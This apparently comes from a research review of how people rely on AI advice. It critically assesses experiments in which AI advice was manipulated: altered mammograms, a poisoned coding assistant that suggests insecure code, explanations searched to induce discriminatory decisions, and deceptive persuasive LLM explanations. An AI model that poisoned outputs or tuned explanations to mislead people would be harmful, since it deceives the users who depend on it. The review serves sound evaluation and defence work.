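People also reject good advice, particularly after seeing an adviser make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency in their 2015 paper *Algorithm aversion*. In most of their experiments, participants predicted how well business students would do and chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and had therefore seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

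This result is compatible with automation bias, because the two kinds of experiment give people different information. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the true outcomes, which made the model's mistakes obvious, whereas the radiologists and residents had to recognise each error for themselves. The same person may well accept an error they don't notice and later give up on a good adviser after an obvious one. In the bird experiment described earlier, the attacker exploited this second reaction by making the classifier fail on birds that participants were sure about. The choice in *Algorithm aversion* was also all or nothing, whereas a doctor with an AI adviser can reject one recommendation and accept the next.

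The same group of people can rely on AI too little in some cases and too much in others. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which doctors using CheXpert, a system that reads scans, often overrode its confident predictions and often abandoned their own better predictions for its uncertain ones.

Under-reliance can also waste most of a good model's benefit. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have discounted good answers, and others may have asked poor questions. Campagner and colleagues found both self-anchoring (sticking to one's own first judgement) and automation bias in data on 330 clinicians from four medical studies.

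### How far the figures carry over

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a usable product's advice would be. Errors made up 30% of the later suggestions in the mammography experiment, half of the estimates that the residents saw, and all of the suggestions in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. The total harm depends heavily on this error rate. Among early-stage residents, a wrong estimate added 32 wrong decisions about patient care per 100 cases in which it appeared. Since half of the estimates were wrong, that is 16 additional wrong decisions per 100 cases overall. If the AI erred in 5% of cases and residents reacted the same way, there would be 1.6 additional wrong decisions per 100 cases.

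People might react differently to rare errors than to frequent ones. Frequent errors give them a chance to become suspicious, so each rare error could be more dangerous, even if rare errors do less harm in total. An attacker can also choose how many cases to corrupt, so the AI's ordinary error rate is a poor predictor of the harm from an attack.

Ordinary AI advice looks much safer than advice with planted errors. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people's average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read an AI's analysis. With GPT-5.1, the analysis helped in 25.6% of cases and did harm in 2.4%. The 2.4% is a share of all cases, including the many in which the analysis was good, so it doesn't measure how people would respond if every analysis pointed the wrong way. The experiments with planted errors are the better guide to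 that, although their error rates are artificial.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, because a researcher can attach a wrong answer to an easy case, while a real system tends to fail on ambiguous cases, where people struggle too. But doctors have less reason to double-check advice about invented patients in a survey than about real patients in a clinic. The choice of questions also matters. Shaw and Nave used puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer even without AI, and Marcoccia and colleagues used questions that many people could not answer. In both cases participants had little basis for questioning the advice, so the results apply more to people who cannot check it than to people who can.

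According to Sánchez, the evidence that relying on AI causes harm in medicine comes from single studies or limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The benefit of expertise is especially uncertain because one experiment included only five very experienced radiologists and the other only ten advanced residents. None of these researchers searched for the wrong answer that people would find most convincing. An attacker with time to experiment could do so, and people might then follow wrong advice more often than they did in these studies.

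## What happens to decisions when the advice or its explanation is manipulated?

A few researchers have manipulated the advice or its explanation and recorded how people responded. Participants often missed the manipulation, and in some experiments it changed their decisions. It is less clear how much harm an attack adds, because several experiments had no comparison group that received the same help without the manipulation.

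The studies also differ in what participants saw. In some, participants looked at an altered image and received no advice. In others, they worked with the AI's corrupted output or read an altered explanation beside an unaltered answer. All of the studies concern single decisions, not attacks planned over many decisions.

### Altered images

An attacker who changes an image can deceive the AI, the person or both. Classic attacks add faint noise, so a radiologist still sees the tumour and may notice that the AI's answer doesn't fit the image. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested an attack that is harder to catch. Using 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, they trained one model to detect breast cancer and others to redraw the images, adding signs of cancer to healthy breasts and removing them from diseased ones.

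The diagnostic model correctly classified 44 of 74 original test images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. Altering the 363 correctly classified images changed the model's answer on 251 of them (69.1%). The attack had a higher success rate at hiding cancer (42 of 44 images) than at making the model diagnose cancer in healthy images (209 of 319).

It is debatable whether the model made a mistake in these cases, because "no cancer" is a fair reading of a picture in which nothing looks like cancer any more. The model was better at telling the redrawn images apart by their apparent diagnosis than at telling the real ones apart by their true diagnosis. The chance that it gave a random cancer image a higher score than a random healthy one was 0.94 for the redrawn images and 0.82 for the real ones. Making the model more robust would therefore do little against this attack. A hospital would have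 to protect the images or compare them with the patient's earlier scans.

Five breast imaging specialists then judged whether images were real or fake, without seeing the AI's answer or making a diagnosis. They first judged 436 images, half of them altered. They then studied 100 examples of the original and altered versions side by side and judged 440 new images. The table gives percentages.

| Reader | Years of experience | Fakes spotted before training | Real images accepted before training | Fakes spotted after training | Real images accepted after training |
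|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29 | 94 | 30 | 85 |
| 2 | 13 | 51 | 65 | 65 | 49 |
| 3 | 12 | 35 | 100 | 51 | 97 |
| 4 | 7 | 71 | 94 | 70 | 95 |
| 5 | Under 1 | 44 | 61 | 27 | 65 |

Zhou and colleagues report that radiologists spotted 29% to 71% of the fakes, but that range leaves out false alarms. Before training, Reader 5 spotted 44% of the fakes but did not accept 39% of the real images as real, which is barely better than guessing. After training, she did worse than guessing. Only Reader 3 clearly gained from the training. Reader 2 caught more fakes afterwards, but mainly by becoming more suspicious of all the images.

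Zhou and colleagues consider some extra false alarms acceptable if they help catch attacks, but whether they are acceptable depends on how common attacks are. Reader 4, the best of the five, spotted 71% of the fakes and rejected about 6% of the real images. If one image in 1,000 were fake, she would flag about 84 real images for every fake one, which few clinics would tolerate for long.

Zhou and colleagues also did not test what the radiologists would have diagnosed, though someone who takes an altered image for a real one will presumably diagnose what it shows. The radiologists did not have the patient's history either, which might have exposed some of the fakes. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* reports a study that gave four radiologists the patient's age, sex and main finding, but it too asked them only whether each image was real.

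Changes much subtler than a missing tumour can slightly bias human perception. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered images to mislead several vision models at once, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People chose the wrong category more often than with unaltered images. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the picture wasn't of a cat.

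Neither experiment included AI advice, so they measured how people perceive images, not how much they rely on AI advice. They also forced people to choose, and a slight preference for one of two near-identical pictures is very different from mistaking a vase for a cat. Still, they weaken the assumption that a person who looks at the same image as the AI provides an independent check, because the changes that mislead a model can push people in the same direction, though far less strongly.

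### Insecure code from a poisoned assistant

Programmers see an AI adviser's output directly, as code they can accept, edit or ignore. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) tested whether professional developers would catch insecure suggestions from an assistant with poisoned training data. The assistant behaved normally on most topics but suggested code with well-known weaknesses for the tasks in the experiment.

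Thirty developers from three companies took part, in three groups of ten. One group had a code-generation tool, which writes a whole passage of code from a description in English. Another had a code-completion tool, which suggests how to continue what the developer is typing. The third had no AI tool but could search the web. All thirty had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch records from a database and look up an internet address. The researchers did not tell the developers that the tools were poisoned or that the study was about security.

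The table shows the percentage of developers whose finished code contained each weakness, and the percentage who got that weakness by accepting the poisoned suggestion. One developer without a tool failed the encryption task, so the first two figures in that column are out of nine developers.

| Weakness | No AI tool | Completion tool | Of which poisoned | Generation tool | Of which poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
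| Unsafe encryption key | 44 | 80 | 40 | 100 | 90 |
| Weak encryption method | 11 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 80 |
| Database query open to attack | 90 | 80 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| System command open to attack | 20 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

The share of people who accept bad advice can be a misleading measure of harm. In the database task, nine of the ten developers with the generation tool accepted the poisoned suggestion, but nine of the ten without a tool also wrote a vulnerable query. The poisoned assistant therefore apparently did no harm on this task compared with having no assistant. It may still have done a great deal of harm compared with a clean assistant, which could have written a secure query for developers who didn't know how.

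Oh and colleagues had no group with a clean assistant, so nobody can calculate how many decision errors the attack caused in any of the tasks. In the other rows, the difference between the groups combines the effect of having an assistant with the effect of the poisoning. The effect of having an assistant could be substantial. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 40% of 1,689 programs from GitHub Copilot, an assistant nobody had tampered with, were vulnerable.

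The groups were also small, so one developer's result changes a percentage by ten points. Some of the gaps are still unlikely to be due to chance, such as the one between 11% and 80% for the weak encryption method.

The way developers worked explains much of the difference between the two tools. Those with the completion tool usually started by looking for code on the web, and many pasted it in whole, so the tool had no chance to suggest any. Those with the generation tool went to it first, skimmed its code, checked that it ran and moved on. The completion tool caused harm at other points in the work. For example, one developer had already picked a secure encryption method when an unrelated error appeared. He asked the tool for help and accepted an insecure method as part of the fix.

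In a separate survey of 238 people, mostly computer science students, 51% said they often or always trusted code from completion tools, and only 12% said the same of generation tools. In the laboratory, however, developers accepted far more poisoned code from the generation tool. The survey and the experiment involved different people, but a company that used the survey to decide which tool to worry about would have chosen the wrong one.

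Security expertise did not help either. Twelve of the thirty developers worked in cybersecurity, and eight of those twelve were given a poisoned tool. None of the eight used a safe encryption key, whereas two of the twelve other developers with a poisoned tool did. Interviews afterwards showed that most of the experts knew about the weaknesses but had concentrated on getting the code to work in the time available. The advanced radiology residents described earlier resisted misleading estimates well, but judging the finding was their whole task. For the developers, security was one requirement among several, and no one had asked them to check it.

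The participants had less reason to be careful than they would at work because nobody was going to use the program, as Oh et al. acknowledge. The results also describe only one developer working with one tool. In most companies, colleagues and automated scanners would also check the code before release, and good code review might catch many of the same errors.

### Explanations tuned to their readers

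Predicting reoffending, the task described earlier, was one of four in which Li and Yin changed the AI's explanations but not its answers. The other three tasks were to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a passage of text was politically biased and whether a comment was toxic. The AI was right 62% to 86% of the time, depending on the task.

They first recruited 272 people and recorded how they responded to ordinary explanations. These came from SHAP and LIME, two standard methods of scoring how much each feature of a case counted. Some participants saw versions with a few scores hidden or exaggerated, which showed how people reacted to unusual explanations. Li and Yin then fitted a small neural network to the responses:

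y_h = H(x, y_m, e)

Here x is the case, y_m is the AI's recommendation, e is the list of scores, and y_h is the person's decision. Such a network is a simple user model, a mathematical description of how a person responds to advice.

With the network in hand, they chose the decision they wanted for each case and searched for a new list of scores, e′, that made the network predict that decision. The new scores still had to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation:

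sign(Σ e′ᵢ) = sign(y_m)

The search needed the network and the AI's recommendation, but no access to the AI itself.

Li and Yin chose target decisions that discriminated between groups. They tried to make participants guess high incomes for men and low incomes for women, rate Democratic-leaning texts as biased and Republican-leaning texts as fair, and rate comments as toxic when aimed at white people but harmless when aimed at Black people. They tested this on 913 new participants, who judged 15 cases each. Some saw manipulated explanations, and the others saw explanations from SHAP or LIME.

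Fairness here means that people make each kind of mistake equally often about both groups. In the reoffending task, a false positive is a prediction that someone will reoffend when they do not. Li and Yin measured unfairness as how much more often participants made this mistake about Black defendants than about white ones. They calculated the same difference for false negatives.

| Task | People used to fit the network | Network's accuracy | People shown manipulated explanations | People shown SHAP or LIME | Where fairness fell |
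|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 78 | 74% | 82 | 151 | False positives (p < 0.05) |
| Reoffending | 80 | 79% | 92 | 160 | False positives (p < 0.05) |
| Political bias | 72 | 65% | 71 | 119 | False negatives (p < 0.01) |
| Toxicity | 42 | 76% | 65 | 173 | False positives (p < 0.1) |

Li and Yin used two measures on four tasks and report a significant effect in three of the eight comparisons and a marginal effect in one other. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce that many, but the attack did not make every kind of error more unequal in every task.

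The attacker needed only a modestly accurate model of people's decisions and little data. On the political bias task, the manipulated explanations had a clear effect even though the network predicted only 65% of people's decisions correctly. Data from between 42 and 80 volunteers per task was enough. A company that logs how its staff respond to AI advice would hold much more, which is why Li and Yin urge people to protect such records.

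The evidence that people noticed nothing odd is indirect, because Li and Yin never asked participants whether something looked wrong. In an exit survey, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as usefulness and transparency, and the ratings for manipulated and ordinary explanations mostly did not differ significantly. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so none could compare. Someone might also find an explanation odd and still rate it 3 out of 5 for usefulness.

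In the toxicity task, people did report significantly less trust in the AI when its explanations were manipulated than when they came from LIME. People probably know more about insults than about the statistics of reoffending, so they may have been better able to see that the manipulated explanations attributed the toxicity to the wrong words.

Ordinary explanations also made the attack somewhat harder to notice. Li and Yin measured how closely the sum of the scores in each explanation tracked the AI's prediction. In the income task, the correlation was 0.88 for SHAP, 0.57 for the manipulated explanations and 0.41 for LIME. A person used to LIME would therefore have had little reason to think the manipulated scores matched the prediction unusually poorly.

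This is the best-controlled of the experiments on manipulated advice, because it changed only the explanations and kept the cases and the AI's predictions the same. Its weakness is that the participants were online workers who spent an average of six to seven minutes on the whole study, less than half a minute per case. A judge or a loan officer would usually take longer and know more, though some officials also work through long lists of cases quickly.

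Li and Yin also used the method to help people decide well. They adjusted explanations to steer people toward the decision that a combination of human and AI judgement suggested was most likely right, which made people more accurate in three of the four tasks. An evaluator could use the same search to find the most misleading explanations before an attacker does.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

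Language models can explain themselves in fluent prose, which gives an attacker many more ways to persuade. Fan and colleagues considered an attacker who cannot change the AI's answer but can choose how the AI argues for it. The attacker picks the type of reasoning, type of evidence, tone and visual format, for example a step-by-step argument with statistics in a neutral voice.

To measure the effect, they define the trust miscalibration gap. For a question q and a style of explanation s, it is

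ΔT(q, s) = E[T(q, e_A)] − E[T(q, e_B)]

When the AI gets a question wrong, the attacker wants an explanation that makes people trust the answer as much as possible compared with an honest explanation. Trust is measured on a scale from 1 to 7 and averaged over people.

A gap of zero is harmful, because it means people trust wrong answers as much as right ones. Someone who always recognised errors might give right answers a 7 and wrong ones a 1, for a gap of −6, so the best result for users is a large negative number. Fan and colleagues reverse the subtraction when they compare age groups and levels of education, so the sign flips in those comparisons.

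The 205 participants each saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions with an AI's answer and explanation. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. A language model wrote the explanations, and the researchers dropped those that another language model had rated least convincing. For each question, participants rated their trust in the answer and said what they based it on. They named the explanation about 65% of the time, both for right answers and for wrong ones. When they did, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

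These are the nearly equal ratings mentioned earlier, but they come from a selected set of responses. Many people who recognised an answer as wrong would have said they were relying on their own knowledge, which would have excluded their ratings from this comparison. Where people did report relying on their own knowledge, trust fell from 5.76 for right answers to 4.47 for wrong ones. Over all questions, it was 4.75 for right answers and 4.38 for wrong ones, so people did distinguish between them, but not by much. Fan and colleagues describe the gap as positive, but by their own formula it is −0.37 overall and −0.06 where people relied on the explanation.

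How well they did so depended strongly on the question.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Hard | 4.72 | 4.52 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
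| Politics and history | 3.82 | 4.92 |

People trusted wrong answers 1.29 points less than right ones on easy questions, but 0.20 points more on hard questions. The reversal is statistically significant but small, and it may simply reflect how exams are written. Exam writers choose wrong options that will tempt students who don't know the subject, so the right answer to a hard question can look less likely than a wrong one, whatever explanation comes with it.

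The experiment does not show that a persuasive explanation raises trust. The formula compares two explanations that argue differently for the same answer. In the experiment, the honest explanations accompanied right answers and the attacker's accompanied wrong ones, and both followed the same templates. The two conditions therefore differ in whether the answer is correct at least as much as in how the AI argues for it. If people could not tell which answers to hard questions were right, they would trust both about equally even if every explanation were bland. A better test would have compared trust in the same wrong answer when it came with a persuasive explanation and when it came with a plain one.

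In a comparison of explanation styles, explanations that cited sources or statistics earned more trust than plain ones in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or sympathy. These patterns fit the idea that attackers do best by sounding like experts.

Fan and colleagues also rank complete combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and format, with gaps from +0.91 down to −3.51, but this ranking deserves less confidence. Combinations with an equation or a proof fill all of the bottom ten places and five of the top ten. The researchers used such explanations only for mathematics and logic questions, where they had 826 ratings of wrong answers across at least 42 combinations, an average of fewer than 20 each. With so few ratings, some combinations will rank at the top or bottom by chance.

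Some findings about who is vulnerable are based on equally weak evidence. People aged 65 or older showed the largest drop in trust for wrong answers, 1.02 points, but there were only five of them. The difference by education is better supported. Trust fell by about 0.55 points among people with a bachelor's or master's degree, and by 0.19 among those with some college education or an associate degree.

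The most important limit is that the ratings measure trust, not decisions, so nobody can calculate over-reliance from them. Such ratings can be far from behaviour, as with the developers who said they distrusted code-generation tools. A rating of 4.4 out of 7 could go with accepting the answer, rejecting it or looking it up.

### What the explanation adds to a wrong answer

One experiment compares the same wrong answer with and without an explanation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to judge 20 statements each, which were either news headlines or trivia. Participants rated how true a statement seemed, from 1 to 5, then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others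 also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early large language model.

A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points. Adding a deceptive explanation raised it by a further 0.32, so the verdict alone accounted for about two thirds of the total effect. Wrong verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines, and explanations lowered it further. Unlike the experiment by Fan and colleagues, this comparison holds the answer constant, so it supports the claim that a misleading explanation does harm beyond that of the wrong answer.

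Danry and colleagues also claim that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones. In the 2024 version of their study, ratings moved 0.29 points more after a deceptive explanation than after an honest one for false headlines, and 0.40 points more for true headlines. They had not planned this analysis in advance. They published a later version in 2025 under the title *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*.

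The deceptive explanations may have changed ratings more because they had more room to do so, not because they were better arguments. If someone rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, an honest explanation can raise that rating by at most one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by up to three. Deception has this advantage whenever people start out roughly right.

The researchers checked whether each explanation, if true, would establish the verdict. People found explanations that failed this test less convincing when the headline was false, but failing made no significant difference when the headline was true. An attacker who can produce valid-looking arguments from false premises would avoid this weakness, and current language models are much better at this than GPT-3 was.

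Personal qualities offered little protection. People who scored higher on questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test were not significantly better at resisting wrong verdicts, unlike those with higher reasoning scores in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The difference may lie in the material, since careful thought can solve a puzzle but cannot reveal whether a news event took place. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation, but because they rated their own knowledge, this may reflect overconfidence rather than expertise.

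The trivia results warrant some caution. In one of the paper's sample items, the statement "The black box in a plane is black" is labeled true and an explanation that the box is bright orange is labeled deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If the experiment included the item with those labels, people who followed the "deceptive" advice became better informed. The findings above concern headlines, so they do not depend on this item.

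Danry and colleagues measured participants' beliefs about statements. This is closer to measuring decisions than asking for trust ratings, but the participants faced no consequences for their answers. The study also compared misleading explanations with no explanation, whereas an attacker tampering with a real adviser would often be replacing an existing explanation. When the AI is wrong, its ordinary explanation will usually support the wrong answer too, so the attack adds only the difference in effect between that explanation and a more persuasive one. An experiment could measure this difference by giving people the same wrong answers with each kind of explanation and recording what they decide.

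## How can an evaluation model a person's reliance on AI?

Testing every attack on people would be slow and expensive, so evaluators often need to predict how people would respond. Li and Yin made these predictions with the small neural network that helped them find misleading explanations. Other user models range from a single number to a language model that simulates the person. More detailed models can represent more kinds of attack but need more data, and the evidence so far doesn't support using any of them in place of people.

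### A fixed chance of following advice

The simplest user model assumes that a person follows the advice with a fixed probability, J, and otherwise makes the decision they would have made alone. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) applies this model to judges who receive an algorithm's risk scores. A judge's rate of agreement with the algorithm is higher than J because the judge's own decisions sometimes match its recommendations. If J is 0.6 and the judge's own decisions match the algorithm's 70% of the time, they agree in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% of cases.

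If an attack raises the share of wrong advice from 10% to 90% and J is 0.6, the share of wrong decisions rises by 0.6 × 80 = 48 percentage points. Under this model, the harm is always J times the increase in wrong advice, so a test of the AI alone would rank attacks in the right order. This formula can't hold for attacks that leave the AI's answer unchanged, such as Li and Yin's, or for errors so obvious that people reject them.

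A better model uses one rate for right advice and another for wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) borrows the terms of signal detection, calling the share of right advice that people follow the hit rate (HR) and the share of wrong advice that they follow the false alarm rate (FAR). If a is the share of advice that is right and there are only two options, then

share of right decisions = a · HR + (1 − a) · (1 − FAR)

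Suppose a person follows 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice (the false alarm rate). If 90% of the advice is right, 78% of the person's decisions are right. An attack that makes half of the advice wrong lowers that share to 70%. If the attack also makes the wrong advice persuasive enough to raise the false alarm rate to 80%, the share falls to 50%. An evaluator who measured the false alarm rate on ordinary errors and assumed it would stay the same under attack would miss most of the damage.

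### How far advice moves an estimate

Many judgements are matters of degree, such as how likely a lump is to be cancer. For these, psychologists measure the weight of advice, which Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, define as

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a doctor first puts the risk at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 50%, she has moved halfway to the advice, so its weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. It can become very large when her first answer is close to the advice, so researchers usually limit it to between -1 and 1. Vodrahalli and colleagues capped it at 5 to include people who end up more certain than the adviser.

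The weight shows how far an attack would move the doctor's estimate, but whether her decision changes depends on the probability at which she would act. If an attacker lowers the AI's estimate from 80% to 30%, her final estimate falls from 50% to 25%. If she orders a biopsy at 40% or above, the attack stops her from ordering one, but if her threshold is 20%, she still orders it.

The same average weight can also result from very different behaviour. With a mean of 0.3, everyone might move 30% of the way towards the advice, or three people in ten might adopt it completely while the rest ignore it. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore split the process into two steps, "activation" (whether a person uses the advice at all) and "integration" (how far the person then moves towards it).

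The researchers recruited more than 1,100 online workers, most of whom judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic or how much a person earned. Participants answered on a sliding scale, saw advice and answered again. The advice came from the average answers of earlier participants, but they told some people that it came from an AI and others that it came from humans. People who believed it came from an AI changed their answers 34% to 54.5% of the time, depending on the task, with sarcasm the lowest and cities the highest. The supposed source affected how often people used the advice, but made no significant difference to how much they changed their answers when they used it.

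The researchers also estimated how confidence affects whether people use advice. The odds that someone would use the advice were about 44% lower when their confidence in their first answer was one standard deviation higher, and about 24% higher when the advice's confidence was one standard deviation higher. In another test, 37 dermatologists decided whether to biopsy skin lesions and changed their answers about 30% of the time. The more experienced dermatologists used the advice less often, but experience had no significant effect on how much they changed their answers when they did use it.

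The two steps let an evaluator separate attacks that get people to consider the advice, for instance by displaying false confidence, from attacks that change the advice itself. But both this model and the weight of advice detect influence only when a person changes their answer, so they miss attacks that confirm a mistake the person has already made. Participants also never learned whether the advice had been right, so the results can't show how reliance changes with experience.

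### Trust that builds and falls

To represent that change, Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Each success by the machine adds an amount ws to α, and each failure adds wf to β. Predicted trust is the mean of the curve, α/(α + β). If α and β both start at 1, then after ns successes and nf failures

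trust = (1 + ws·ns) / (2 + ws·ns + wf·nf)

Suppose a failure counts twice as much as a success, with ws = 1 and wf = 2. Trust starts at 0.5, and nine successes in a row raise it to 10/11, or 0.91. The table shows how a single failure changes trust if it comes before or after those nine successes.

| | After case 1 | After case 5 | After case 9 | After case 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure first | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
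| Failure last | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Both sequences end at 10/13, or 0.77. The model only adds up successes and failures, so their order cannot affect the final value.

The order of the advice does affect how much harm is done. Suppose that people follow advice with a probability equal to their current trust. Moving the wrong recommendation from first to last raises the chance that they follow it from 50% to 91%, but it also raises the average number of the nine right recommendations they follow from about 5.2 to about 7.1. An evaluator who measured trust only at the end would see no difference between the two attacks.

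The model may also mispredict a person's trust after an attack. It treats someone the AI has just misled the same as someone misled nine cases ago, whereas the smoothing model in Fan and colleagues' simulation gives recent cases more weight. It also reacts more slowly as the record grows. After 90 successes and 10 failures, trust is 0.81, and ten further failures in a row would lower it only to 0.69. Most people would probably lose trust faster. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume the machine's ability stays constant, but an attack changes that ability.

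They also assume that people find out immediately whether the machine succeeded. If the person doesn't notice that the tenth recommendation is wrong, they will count it as a success, and their trust will rise to 0.92 instead of falling to 0.77. To simulate a hidden attack, an evaluator therefore has to enter the outcome the person believes happened into the model.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones that warned of threats. Participants rated their trust after every trial. The researchers predicted each person's remaining ratings from the first ten, every tenth one after that, and data from the other 38 participants. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. The earlier models were at some disadvantage because the researchers had removed their inputs about people's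 behaviour so that all three models used the same data. For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did.

Guo and Yang found that the model fitted some people poorly, namely "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. More importantly for an evaluator, the model predicts the trust people report. Predicting their reliance requires a further assumption, like the one above that people follow advice with a probability equal to their trust.

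### Hidden states of trust

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, predict reliance directly. Their hidden Markov model assumes that a person is always in one of several states that nobody can observe, and estimates these states from what the person does. It has three parts:

- starting state: P(z₁ | x₁, o)
- change of state: P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, xₜ, eₜ₋₁)
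- decision: P(dₜ = accept | zₜ, xₜ, eₜ₋₁)

Here z is the hidden state, o is the person's background (such as age and education), and x is the current case and its stakes. The term e describes whether the AI was right in the previous case and whether the person accepted its advice. The output, d, is the person's decision to accept or reject the AI's advice. Because each state depends on the one before, the order of the AI's successes and failures can affect the person's final state.

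To fit the model, Li and colleagues had 245 online workers guess whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI gave advice that was right in 15 of the 20 cases, and participants learned after each guess whether it was right. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one. The model fitted best with three states, which the researchers labelled low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each state accepted advice.

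The researchers then predicted the decisions of people whose data they had not used for fitting. They scored the predictions by macro-F1, which weights acceptances and rejections equally, so a model can't score well by always predicting the more common choice. The hidden-state model beat three standard machine-learning methods, a model of people weighing costs and benefits, and a model with an explicit formula for trust. The trust-formula model sometimes matched it in predicting what share of the group would accept advice, but was significantly worse at predicting individuals' decisions.

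The fitted model suggests that trust is steadier when more is at stake. Puzzlingly, people in the low-trust state were 23 percentage points more likely to move to medium trust after accepting wrong advice than after accepting right advice. "Trust" is the researchers' name for a statistical pattern in people's acceptance of advice, and this result suggests that the pattern also reflects something else.

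Feedback on the previous case improved the model's predictions more than details of the current case did. This limits the model's use where feedback arrives late, such as in a clinic, where doctors may not discover a missed cancer for months. Li and colleagues also studied only one task, with non-expert participants.

### Programs that play the person

All of these models need data from people, and none can hold a conversation. Evaluators therefore increasingly use simulated users, usually language models instructed to behave like people. This costs little, but it works only if the language model responds to advice as people do.

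*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tests this most directly. Wang and Hu used the published results of an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw only the start of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and then chose whether to use that answer or look it up themselves. They gave language models the same questions. The table shows the percentage of times that people and some of the models chose to rely on the AI, for two of the five subject areas.

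| | Maths, certain | Maths, fairly sure | Maths, unsure | Law, certain | Law, fairly sure | Law, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 59 | 15 | 83 | 50 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 95 | 95 | 83 | 86 | 88 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55 | 49 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Small | 43 | 35 | 14 | 33 | 24 | 7 |

Mistral Small came closest to people overall, but its reliance rates were still off by 22.5 percentage points on average. The models also got differences between conditions wrong, so an evaluator can't count on these errors cancelling out when comparing clean and attacked advice. Across the five subjects, replacing doubtful wording with confident wording raised people's reliance by about 77 points and Mistral Small's by only 32. Using Mistral Small as the simulated user to test an attack that makes an adviser sound more certain would therefore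 understate the effect by more than half.

Smaller differences were even harder to predict. Mistral Small had an average error of 8.3 points when predicting how reliance varied between subjects. A rule that assumed no variation had an error of 4.6, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the human experiment would give an error of about 3.5. Assigning the models varied personalities did not solve the problem. It brought Phi's overall rates closer to people's but made its predicted differences between subjects less accurate.

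These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters. A stronger model might do better, but more capable models are not reliably better at simulating people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service problems to an AI agent. On an index of how closely behaviour and ratings matched those of people, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were more lifelike within OpenAI's GPT series, but not consistently among other models. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which had language models act as participants in published experiments, likewise found that larger models did not reliably match people better.

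Simulated users can make an attack look either too strong or too weak. Those in the customer-service study were too cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course without objecting. A test that used them might overstate how often people accept bad advice. But simulated users also often know too much. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) reports that language models playing Norwegian ten- and eleven-year-olds got nearly everything right on a reading test, while real pupils averaged 69%. A simulated user that already knows the answer will catch errors that would fool a person.

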